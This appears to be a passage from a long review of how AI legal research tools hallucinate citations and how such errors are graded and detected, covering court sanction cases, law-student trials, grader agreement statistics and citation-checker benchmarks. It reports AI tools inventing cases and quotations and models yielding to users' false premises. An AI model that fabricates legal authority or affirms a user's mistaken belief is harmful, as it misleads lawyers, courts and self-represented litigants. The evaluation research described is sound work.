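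Robinson had used an AI tool called Irys. She wrote that she had wrongly believed it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it "performed an internal cite check". The nonexistent cases are therefore not evidence about Westlaw's accuracy, but they show what can happen when a lawyer thinks the software has already checked the citations. The lead trial lawyer, Kenneth Katel, told the court he had not known she used AI.

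The homeowner's lawyers found the errors and raised them at a conference on August 7, 2026. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, dates the incident to March 31, so some of the false citations may have gone unnoticed for four months.

Other cases are even harder to attribute to one product. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used Google Gemini and the AI research tools in Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel to prepare an outline for a brief. TechYes' *Judge slams lawyers ai bogus research* quotes the judge's finding that apparently nobody at either law firm had checked the research before filing. After the judge asked about two nonexistent authorities, the lawyers submitted a corrected brief that still contained made-up citations. Without a record of each tool's output, an outsider cannot tell which tool produced the false citations.

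A law firm's in-house AI can also invent cases. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* describes a 2025 sanction in Wyoming over eight nonexistent cases that came from the personal injury firm Morgan & Morgan's own AI platform.

### How reviewers miss them

Lawyers in some of these cases had a review procedure, but it was not thorough enough to catch the errors. One lawyer described a four-step process in which a supervising attorney reviewed every brief but only spot-checked the citations, according to a 2025 order from the District of Arizona. If three of a brief's 20 citations are false and a reviewer checks five at random, the reviewer has about a 40 percent chance of missing all three.

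A reviewer can also notice a problem and fix only the visible part. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law. This made the remaining errors harder to find.

Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for errors, and sometimes they find them. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff pointed out that a government lawyer's response contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented case holdings, and the court's own review confirmed this.

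In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were made up. The opposing lawyers did not alert the court and seem to have learned of the problem only when the judges raised it, according to the ABA Journal. Two months later, a court in Minneapolis called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations to nonexistent cases. If opposing lawyers can miss that many false quotations in one brief, they probably miss the error in many briefs that misdescribe a single case, and those briefs never enter Charlotin's database.

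### A randomized trial with law students

Court records contain only failures, so they cannot show how well users do on average. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026, first released in March 2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues examined the finished work of everyone in an experiment, whether or not it contained errors.

The participants were 127 upper-level students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan. Each completed six tasks, including a persuasive letter, a non-disclosure agreement and an analysis of a complaint. The trial's public registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), describes the tasks as typical work for a junior lawyer. For each task, students were randomly assigned to use Vincent AI, OpenAI's general model o1-preview or no AI.

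The results below come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, both of which covered the first version.

| Result | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six tasks | 8–15% | 10–28% | Baseline |
| Reduction in time, on five of the six tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% | Baseline |
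| Hallucinations in all the finished work | 3 | 11 | 4 |

The published version reports statistically significant productivity gains of 50 to 130 percent on five tasks, a narrower range than in the first version. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* lists 137 students in the published version. Law firms and the two universities paid for the study, and the makers of both tools provided free access but no money.

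The quality gains came mainly from clearer, better organized and more professional writing, though o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three tasks. Students who used o1-preview were more accurate when analyzing a single document they were given, but Vincent AI reduced accuracy on one task. A supervising lawyer who treats polished writing as a sign of careful research could therefore be misled.

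The hallucination counts are too small to rank the tools with confidence. If hallucinations were independent and each group did the same amount of work, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about 12 percent of the time. A difference between 3 and 4 is not meaningful. vLex, which then owned Vincent AI, nevertheless advertised in a press release, *Ready for Primetime* (2025), that the tool had hallucinated less than the students. The more cautious published conclusion is that Vincent AI did not introduce more hallucinations.

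The counts also don't show how many errors the students caught. Three hallucinations in roughly 250 assignments is low compared with the rates in the Stanford test, but the tasks, products and counting methods were different. The count may be low because Vincent AI made few errors or because the students removed many. Researchers could find out by saving every answer a tool gives and comparing it with what the user hands in.

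Earlier models had much less effect on quality. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

In April 2026, a Minnesota team that again included Schwarcz published an experiment with about 100 second- and third-year law students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Students who used AI early in their work did better later, even without it, which surprised the researchers. The American Arbitration Association's interview with Schwarcz, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, also covers the risks of using AI to revise legal analysis.

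In July, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reported that an assistant built for the task made people faster and more accurate at reviewing debt collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. The assistant highlighted and cited passages in the documents. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time by 30 percent without a measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

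These results suggest that users can check a tool's work efficiently when it takes them straight to the relevant passage. But this only works if the passage is in the documents they have, and in legal research the most important source may be one the tool never found.

### Errors of omission

A careful reader can catch an error of commission, such as a false quotation, by looking up the source. Errors of omission, such as a missed controlling case or an exception left out of a rule, are harder to catch because nothing in the answer points to them.

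Suppose a tool answers the question about disability and commuting with a real Sixth Circuit decision that supports every sentence, but misses a later decision in which the same court created an exception. A lawyer who checked the citations would find nothing wrong with them. A citator would show the later decision if that decision cited the earlier one. If it relied on a different line of cases, the lawyer would have to redo the research to find it.

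Omissions limit how much time a tool can save. A lawyer can check ten citations by reading ten sources, but has no similar list of what the answer left out. Checking only the citations therefore leaves an unknown risk of omissions, and repeating the whole search to find them would use up most of the time the tool saved.

Opposing lawyers will cite a missed case that helps their own client, but they have much less reason to look for one that would have helped the other side. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to disclose controlling authority directly against their own client, but only if they know about it.

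Experts can test for omissions by listing in advance what a good answer must contain, as attorneys did for *Legal Research Bench*. Lawyers researching a new question have no such list to check the answer against.

In an informal trial in New Jersey, experienced public defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from documents. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) lists three main failures: hallucinations or incorrect references, a poor grasp of nuanced legal contexts, and incomplete output. Experienced defenders may recognize an incomplete answer because they already know much of the law, but a new lawyer would be less likely to notice what is missing.

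Hicks describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes left strong arguments from earlier filings out of a brief or conceded points that the client did not need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. Such a brief would not enter Charlotin's database either, because the court would have no reason to mention AI in its decision.

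### People without lawyers

People who represent themselves are more exposed to both kinds of error, partly because they are more likely to start from a mistaken idea of the law. For example, a tenant might believe that a landlord must always give 60 days' notice, when the applicable law requires 30, and ask for help writing an objection on that basis. If the tool doesn't correct this assumption, it will produce a persuasive document based on the wrong rule. A lawyer might catch the mistake before asking or when reading the answer, but to the tenant the answer looks like confirmation.

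Language models can be much less accurate when a user states a false belief. Clio cites figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 64.4 percent when the user presented a false statement as fact, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 to 14.4 percent. The models did better when the prompt attributed the belief to someone else. These are general results for older models, not rates for legal questions. In the Stanford test, GPT-4, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool handled most of the false-premise questions accurately. But legal experts wrote those questions and, unlike the tenant, knew the premises were false.

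Checking the answer is also harder for self-represented litigants. Hicks notes that anyone can use CourtListener to see whether a case exists, but commercial citators come with paid research subscriptions. One self-represented litigant in New York told a court that he had no access to specialized legal tools, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Even with full access, someone without legal training may struggle to tell a holding from a passing remark, or a binding decision from a persuasive one.

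Dahl and colleagues warned in 2024 that people without a lawyer stood to gain the most from these models but also faced the greatest risks. Court records include only those who filed something. A tenant who moves out because a chatbot failed to mention a valid defense never appears before a judge and may never learn that the answer was incomplete.

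## How do legal experts grade the answers, and how far do they agree?

Unlike most users of AI legal research tools, expert graders have a reference answer and time to read every cited source. With these and detailed instructions, they agree fairly well. In the Stanford test, two graders gave the same label to 85 percent of the answers they both graded. Experts agree much less when they score the overall quality of a piece of legal writing.

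### Grading one answer

Much of the work of grading is done when the questions are written. The question about disability and commuting names the Sixth Circuit, but it should also give a date, because that court could later change its position. Drozdov and colleagues had attorneys add an "answer as of" date to questions in *Legal Research Bench* where the law might change. They kept a question only if its answer was objective enough for attorneys to agree on, which makes grading easier but excludes many of the judgment calls that clients pay for.

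A small wording error can also make a question inaccurate. After registering their questions, Magesh and colleagues had to change "midwife" to "nurse practitioner" in one because the original did not accurately describe the change in the law.

Next, someone has to settle the reference answer. The Stanford team used different references for different types of question:

| Type of question | Reference |
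|---|---|
| Bar exam problems | The exam company's answer key |
| Disagreements between appeals courts | Bloomberg Law's description of the rule in the named court, with a check for overruled cases |
| Local court rules | The rules on the court's website |
| Well-known doctrines | The graders' own knowledge |
| False premises | A list of acceptable replies, such as that no such case exists |

The graders' own knowledge is the weakest of these references, because another grader has nothing to check it against. For *Legal Research Bench*, an attorney wrote a full answer with sources and grading criteria, and at least one other attorney reviewed it. The attorneys could use AI only for light copyediting, which kept a model's mistakes out of the answer key.

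Ideally, graders should not know which tool wrote an answer. Vals AI hid this from the graders in its 2025 study. The Stanford grading instructions include no such step, so a grader who expected a product to do badly might have graded its answers more harshly. Removing the name may not be enough, since graders might recognize a product by the length and layout of its answers. A second grader should not see the first grade either. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal writing, cites evidence that graders drift toward a grade they have already seen.

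Suppose a tool answers the commuting question in two paragraphs and cites two Sixth Circuit decisions. Under the Stanford instructions, the grader first looks for false statements. If there are any, the grader can skip the citations. Otherwise, the grader opens both decisions to confirm that they exist, finds the relevant passages, and reads enough of each opinion to tell whether the court adopted the statement or was only reporting a party's argument. The grader then checks both cases in a citator.

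Some answers fall between the labels, so the instructions include rules for common complications:

- A source counts as support if it cites another document that supports the statement. This is generous, because a lawyer would have to follow the second citation to reach the governing law.
- One citation can support two statements, but only if the source covers both. *Obergefell* can support a sentence about interracial marriage as well as one about same-sex marriage, because the opinion discusses the earlier case on interracial marriage.
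- If one statement has no citation and another has a wrong one, the grader records the more serious problem and labels the answer misgrounded.

When experts disagree, researchers can average the grades, take a majority vote or ask another expert to decide. Vals AI gives scores of zero an extra check. This protects tools from unfair zeros, but it can only raise scores, because scores that may be too high don't get the same attention.

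In the Stanford test, one of three graders labeled each of the 808 answers, and a fourth independently labeled 48 of them. The other 760, about 94 percent, had only one grader. The second set of labels measured how consistent the grading was, but could not correct errors in those 760 answers.

### Who does the grading

Practicing lawyers can judge well whether an answer would be safe to give a client, especially in their own field. Law librarians, who also graded for Vals AI, spend more of their time on databases and citators, so they may be better at noticing that a tool missed the leading case or relied on a weak source.

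Academics are a natural choice for grading answers on contested doctrine and for writing the definitions that other graders apply, but they may expect the thoroughness of an exam answer when a client needs two sentences. Law students and recent graduates can check whether a case exists and whether a quotation matches if they have written rules to follow. They are a riskier choice for deciding whether a remark was part of the holding. There is little direct evidence comparing these groups, so these assessments are based mostly on each group's training.

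### What a kappa of 0.77 means

The fourth Stanford grader gave the same overall label (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) as the first grader on 41 of the 48 answers, or 85.4 percent. Some of that agreement would have occurred even if both had labeled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77. With raw agreement of 85.4 percent, that implies chance agreement of about 37 percent, since (0.854 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) is about 0.77.

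The labels in the full test help explain a figure like that. Across all four products, about 44 percent of answers were accurate, 29 percent incomplete and 27 percent hallucinated. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would both choose "accurate" 19 percent of the time, "incomplete" 8 percent and "hallucinated" 7 percent, for a total of about 35 percent. They would therefore disagree on nearly two-thirds of answers. The Stanford graders disagreed on 15 percent, about 77 percent less than would be expected from random labeling.

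*LAMUS* (2026), a collection of labeled passages from US court opinions, reproduces a widely used scale on which a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial". The Stanford figure is near the top of that range, but it comes from only 48 answers, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the raw agreement runs from about 73 to 93 percent. The sample also doesn't exactly represent the whole test, because it included extra questions about citation format, which were added because they are particularly technical.

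Graders disagreed on one answer in seven, but the hallucination rates could be off by less than 15 percentage points. If a grader is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, the errors partly cancel out. These errors would distort the comparison between products only if graders were consistently harder on one of them, which is why hiding the product's name matters.

Attorneys working on *Legal Research Bench* had a lower kappa of 0.64. Three of them each made 341 judgments about whether 45 answers met particular criteria, and they agreed 83.4 percent of the time. The Stanford graders' agreement was only two points higher, at 85.4 percent, but the attorneys had just two labels, pass and fail, and passed about two-thirds of the items. Their chance agreement was therefore much higher, at about 53 percent. Even with 85.4 percent agreement, their kappa would have been only about 0.69, so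 the difference in chance agreement accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap between the two kappas.

The tasks also differed. The Stanford graders had to find any error in a whole answer, while the attorneys checked one listed point at a time. The lower kappa therefore does not show that the attorneys were less careful.

What the 83.4 percent measures is also somewhat unclear. Drozdov and colleagues describe it in a table as agreement between pairs of attorneys, but in the text as agreement with the majority of the three. The attorneys were divided on about a quarter of the items if the table is right, but on about half if the text is right, which would be much less reassuring.

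Kappa can be very low even when graders usually agree, if nearly all the labels are the same. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for two graders who gave the same rating 78.6 percent of the time. Most of the ratings fell into one category, so the agreement expected by chance was very high.

The same thing could happen as legal tools improve. Suppose two graders each find 5 hallucinated answers among 100, but only one answer is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100 answers, but kappa is only about 0.16. The low kappa is informative because it reflects how little the graders agree on which answers are hallucinated. A study of a very accurate tool should therefore report how often graders agree on the hallucinated answers as well as overall.

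Kappa also treats labels as separate categories, which makes it a poor fit for grades on a long scale. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal case solutions, uses kappa only for pass/fail decisions and other measures for the grades.

### When experts score quality

Legal educators have known for decades that experts disagree about the quality of legal writing. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, and the reliability of all 17 professors' average grades was 0.96. Averaging grades from many experts can therefore largely overcome their disagreement, but it takes more work.

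In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 papers using a model answer but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same paper differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. In another German mock exam, a point scheme reduced the spread between graders from 5.25 points to 2.94.

Clear rules help for the same reason. Three examiners who graded Thai bar exam essays agreed poorly overall, at 0.36 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, but reached 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit. The exact figures may not carry over to research answers, but they suggest that the Stanford team's detailed instructions are a large part of why its graders agreed.

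### Choosing between two documents

Graders can score each document or compare two and choose the better one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 51 practicing lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience. The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and included drafting arguments against an opponent's brief and advising a company on restrictions before a deal closes. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents against a written list of criteria (a rubric) or compared them in pairs. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

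To tell which method worked better, the researchers needed documents whose order of quality they already knew. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" documents. Each prompt applied the chosen level to six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed the method and found the differences realistic.

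| Measure | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, combining all lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons that favored the intended better document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A correlation of 1 means the lawyers' combined judgments put the three levels in the intended order on every task. Random orders would give an average correlation of 0. In the second row, guessing would give 50 percent, so the rubric scores did only slightly better than guessing.

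Pairwise choice looks almost perfect in the first row because that row combines many opinions. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each independently has a 67 percent chance of choosing correctly, the majority will be right about 93 percent of the time. The second row is a better guide for a study with one or two graders per answer, which would not get the benefit of a majority vote.

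Adding graders improves rubric scores less when the rubric does not measure the difference in question. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. A different rubric might have produced fewer ties, and Nagl notes that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers.

Length also complicates the result. The document meant to be better was the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs, so always choosing the longer document would have identified the better one far more often than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the weaker document in 300 pairs with a new version longer than the excellent one, and had 12 of the lawyers judge those pairs again. The lawyers preferred the excellent document 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent.

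Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the original preference beyond chance, assuming that reversing the lengths changed nothing else. The new versions may also have contained more useful analysis, so some of the effect may not be bias. But the result is a good reason to distrust a preference for a long answer until someone has checked the answer's content.

The experiment is also limited because all six qualities rose and fell together across the quality levels, whereas a real answer may combine deep analysis with a careless citation. The researchers did not test whether the lawyers could find planted false citations. The experiment shows that lawyers can often recognize answers that a model was instructed to write better, which is a different skill from catching a hallucination.

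Pairwise choice cannot produce a hallucination rate, because both answers may be hallucinated, or neither. The method is useful for ranking tools by overall quality, but counting errors requires someone to check each answer against the law.

### Good reasoning and false citations

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) assessed answer quality and hallucination separately. Three language models answered 21 essay questions from the exam, each under three different prompts. Seven members of a university law faculty, one for each subject, scored the 189 answers out of 100 for issue spotting, legal analysis, application to the facts, structure and clarity. A law school graduate then checked every mention of a law or precedent and marked the false ones.

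The table combines the three prompts for each model.

| Model | Average score | False mentions | False mentions per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.9 | 539 of 1,807 (30%) | 8.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.9 | 92 of 801 (11%) | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.9 | 45 of 408 (11%) | 0.7 |

The scores are low; in the real exam, anything below 25 is an automatic failure. Claude 3 Opus and o3 had the same average score, even though o3 made nearly six times as many false mentions. GPT-4o made the fewest false mentions, partly because it cited so little, but had by far the worst score. A single grade for quality would not have shown these differences.

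The professors' comments did not show how common hallucinations were either. Seven comments, all about o3, mentioned invented laws or precedents. But comments were optional and only 104 answers had one, so the professors may have noticed more than they wrote down. Researchers who need a hallucination rate should assign someone to count hallucinations instead of relying on optional comments.

The graduate marked 66.9 percent of the models' mentions of precedents as false, compared with 14.8 percent of their mentions of laws. The models had no database to search, but one of the prompts included the relevant statutes, and all three models had their lowest rate of false mentions with that prompt.

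The definition was narrower than the Stanford one. The graduate checked whether names, numbers and quotations matched the real source, so a real precedent cited for a point it does not support could pass. Only one person scored each subject and one person checked the citations, so the study did not measure agreement on either task.

### Does the authority license the claim?

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose a more detailed standard. They argue that graders should ask whether a legal authority gives a tool a license, or warrant, to make each claim in the circumstances. The authority must meet five conditions:

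1. It exists.
2. It supports the claim.
3. It applies in the relevant court and at the relevant stage of the case.
4. It is current on the date in question.
5. It has the status the tool gives it, so a dissent or a trial court's ruling cannot pass as controlling law.

The main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The answer is wrong because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The cited rule is real and current, and it sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, so the same answer would be right if the opponent were a private company.

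Graders would examine only claims that could change what the user does. They would record whether the source supports each claim directly, by inference, only in part or not at all. They would also have labels for contradictions, inapplicable sources and unsettled law. Finally, they would judge whether the tool responded sensibly, for example by asking for a missing fact or correcting a false premise.

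Each claim would have a weight based on the harm it could do. Suppose an answer makes two sound background claims, weighted 1 each, and one unsupported claim about a deadline, weighted 3. One claim in three is unsupported, but the weighted error rate is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. Weighting addresses the objection from Westlaw's Mike Dahn that a single error rate hides differences in harm, although someone still has to choose the weights.

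Taranukhin and Shwartz compare their proposal mainly with benchmarks that check whether a source exists, is relevant or matches the sentence citing it. The Stanford definition is stricter than those benchmarks because it already requires a true answer and an applicable source. The table applies the proposal and the Stanford definition to four possible answers.

| Answer | Stanford definition | Legal warrant |
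|---|---|---|
| The person suing the agency has 30 days | Hallucinated, because it is false | Fails, with a high weight |
| Ordinary civil cases have a 30-day deadline, with no mention of the agency exception | Unclear: the statement is true, but the rule does not govern this case | Fails, because the source supports only part of what the user needs |
| The person has 60 days, with a wrong date for an unimportant amendment | Hallucinated, because any false statement counts | Probably passes, because the date would not affect the user's decision |
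| In reply to a tenant who asks about a deadline without naming a state: the answer depends on the location, so where do you live? | Incomplete | Passes |

The simpler Stanford definition already catches the most dangerous answer. The new standard is clearer about the second answer, which could cause real trouble if the exception shortened the deadline instead. It is also fairer to a tool that asks a necessary question. Its main advantage is therefore in explaining what went wrong and how much it matters, rather than in finding many errors that the Stanford definition misses.

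Each additional label gives graders another chance to disagree. Taranukhin and Shwartz expect high agreement on whether a source exists, but perhaps not on whether it supports a claim by inference or how later cases have treated it. They recommend reporting agreement separately for each kind of judgment, and recording disagreement about unsettled law instead of forcing a single answer.

They have tried the scheme only on 18 short answers, which they wrote themselves in reply to six questions. All 18 cited or referred to real and relevant sources, but only 7 were appropriate responses. Because they designed many of the answers to fail in particular ways, these numbers don't measure how often real tools fail. No second person labeled the answers independently, so nobody yet knows how much experts would agree.

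Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest testing their proposal by grading the output of real systems and checking whether the new labels change the rankings or the diagnosis of important errors. The published half of the Stanford questions, with its graded answers, would be a good place to start.

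## Can software do the grading or check the citations?

Software can do much of the routine scoring of answers if experts have first written down what a good answer contains. It is also good at finding citations to cases that do not exist. It is much less reliable at noticing when a real case does not support the claim it is cited for, which is the error that matters most in products built on a legal database.

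Grading an answer means comparing it with a standard, while checking a citation means finding the source and reading it. Some products and benchmarks do both, but the evidence on the two tasks is quite different.

### How an automated grader works

In *Legal Research Bench*, a language model reads the tool's answer and marks whether it meets each criterion on the attorneys' list. For the question about disability and commuting, one criterion might be that the answer cites the controlling Sixth Circuit decision. A separate source check fails any answer with a web address that is invalid or leads to something other than the authority claimed. In 4.3 percent of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed the source check.

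Before using an automated grader, Drozdov and colleagues compared three candidates with the majority view of three attorneys on 341 of these yes-or-no judgments.

| Grader | Agreed with the attorney majority | Kappa | Passed what the attorneys failed | Failed what the attorneys passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
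| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% |

The attorneys agreed with each other 83.4 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.64, so all three graders appear to beat the humans. They probably don't, because a majority of three is an easier target than a single colleague. Suppose each attorney is right 91 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two attorneys will then agree on about 84 percent of items, but the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, and a fourth attorney of the same ability would agree with it on about 89 percent. GPT-5.4's 87.4 percent is therefore what one would expect from a grader about as good as one attorney, or slightly worse. (If 83.4 percent is instead the attorneys' agreement with the majority, the grader did better than that.)

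Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because it wrongly passes items about as often as it wrongly fails them, which keeps its average score close to the attorneys' average. The choice seems less obvious for someone who wants to catch bad answers. Wrong passes made up 5.6 percent of all GPT-5.4's judgments, but the attorneys failed only about a third of the items, so GPT-5.4 passed about 17 percent of the items that should have failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only about 9 percent of them, but it also rejected more good work.

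GPT-5.4 gave the same overall result as the attorney majority on 39 of the 45 answers, or 86.7 percent, compared with 87.9 percent for the attorneys. Small errors could have added up to a lower figure, since one wrong mark can change the result for a whole answer.

### When the grader has to judge quality

An automated grader did far worse in *JudgmentBench*, the study in which lawyers evaluated legal documents written to three levels of quality. Yang and colleagues also gave the documents to GPT-5.4, whose rubric scores had an average correlation of −0.25 with the intended order, slightly worse than random. When GPT-5.4 chose between two documents, the correlation was 0.42, well below the 0.91 for the lawyers' combined choices.

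The rubrics awarded points for good features and subtracted points for faults such as hallucinations and irrelevant material, which explains much of the failure.

| Intended quality | Average points earned | Average points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

GPT-5.4 credited the better documents with more good features, but it also deducted more points from them. Without the deductions, it ranked the excellent version above the intermediate one on 83 percent of tasks, up from 37 percent with them. Some of the deductions may have been deserved. The better documents were nearly always longer, which left more room for mistakes, and prompting for excellent work does not guarantee that the law in it is correct.

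Newer graders look much better when they choose between documents. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the intended better document 89 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82 percent, compared with 67 percent for individual lawyers. Always picking the longer document would have done even better, so these results don't show that the models have better legal judgment than lawyers. Yang and colleagues swapped the lengths only for the human graders, so nobody knows how far the models' results would fall if the lengths were swapped for them too. With rubrics, the same two models scored close to chance, at 47 and 53 percent.

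The two benchmarks conflict less than their headline results suggest. *Legal Research Bench* tests whether the grader can tell if a stated point is present, and compares its judgments with those of attorneys who read the same answer. *JudgmentBench* tests whether the grader can tell which document is better overall, and compares its judgments with an order that the researchers created by prompting. Lawyers using the rubrics could hardly recover that order either, so the grader's poor result partly reflects the rubrics.

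### How much guidance the grader needs

In an October 2026 survey of automatic graders of legal writing in several countries, Nagl concludes that criteria written for the specific task improve agreement between software and human graders more than anything else does. The table gives some of the results behind that conclusion, but the rows cannot be ranked against each other because the studies measured agreement differently.

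| Answers graded | What the grader had | Agreement with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| German criminal law papers | A few examples | Near zero or negative | Not reported |
| German public law mock exam | Neither a solution nor a grading scheme | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| The same mock exam | A sample solution and a grading scheme | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| German case solutions | A reference solution and general criteria | 0.76 | 0.63 |
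| US law school finals | The professor's rubric | 0.78 to 0.93 | One question regraded |
| Chinese practice tasks | Detailed criteria written by experts | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.88 |

The increase from 0.58 to 0.91 is large, but it comes from 16 exam papers and one model, GPT-5. The same extra material made its successor, GPT-5.1, agree less with the human graders. On the US finals, dropping the rubric lowered the correlation to between 0.66 and 0.80.

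Grades can also correlate highly with the professor's and still all be too generous. A grader that gave every paper three points more than the professor did would have a perfect correlation and would still pass students who should fail. Something similar happened in a Polish study of model-written judgments for the public procurement appeals exam. The official committee failed all three judgments for fundamental errors and gave them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An automated grader that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. A rubric that awards points for each good feature can pass a document despite a mistake that should fail it, unless the rubric makes that mistake an automatic fail.

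An automated grader given only general criteria may also miss differences between tools that lawyers notice. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 250 real questions from a Facebook group where Bangladeshis ask for legal help. Three licensed lawyers and an automated grader scored the answers for accuracy, legal appropriateness, completeness and clarity. The lawyers rated OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini significantly higher than the other models, but the automated grader found no significant difference. The four criteria could apply to any legal question, so the grader had to determine on its own what Bangladeshi law requires. The study tested older models on a legal system that probably gets little coverage in training data, so the result may not apply to US law, but it fits the pattern in Nagl's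 survey.

### What a citation checker does

Unlike an automated grader, which can work from a page of criteria, a citation checker needs the cited source. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for citation checkers. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of the excerpts. They added 300 statements of what a case held, which language models had written for an earlier study. After checking each statement in Westlaw, they found that only 42 were right.

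The benchmark has five kinds of error, all based on real court filings. The last two columns show the share of errors that two of the tested systems found.

| Error | What is wrong | Number | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | No case has that citation | 158 | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched name | The name belongs to one case and the citation to another | 189 | 100% | 84% |
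| Wrong page | The case is right, but the page does not support the text | 177 | 53% | 4% |
| Altered quotation | The quoted words are not in the opinion | 167 | 95% | 72% |
| Misrepresented content | The case does not support the statement | 416 | 83% | 66% |

Both systems work as agents. The one built on GPT-5 first lists every citation, quotation and legal claim in the excerpt and marks each as pending. It then looks up a citation in CourtListener, opens the opinion if there is one, searches it for the quotation or claim, and changes the mark to correct or hallucinated. It repeats this for up to 30 steps, then lists the passages it has classified as false. The other, Claude Code, is Anthropic's software agent, run here with Claude Opus 4.8 and similar search tools.

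### What an F1 score of 68.8 percent means

Liu and colleagues rank the systems by F1, which combines precision (the share of the checker's warnings that are right) and recall (the share of the real errors that it finds).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a brief contains 10 false passages. A checker raises 8 warnings, and 6 of them are right. Its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75 percent, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67 percent. A checker that flagged every passage would have perfect recall, but its low precision would lower its F1.

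Claude Code had the best F1, at 68.8 percent, with precision of 76.1 percent and recall of 62.8 percent. The GPT-5 agent had higher recall, at 84.4 percent, but its precision of 40.8 percent brought its F1 down to 55.0 percent. For every 100 errors, the GPT-5 agent would find about 84 and raise about 120 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about 63 and raise about 20. A lawyer about to sign a brief might well prefer the GPT-5 agent, since checking a false alarm takes a few minutes and missing an invented quotation can lead to sanctions. A court clerk screening hundreds of filings might prefer Claude Code. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so it doesn't exactly match the priorities of either.

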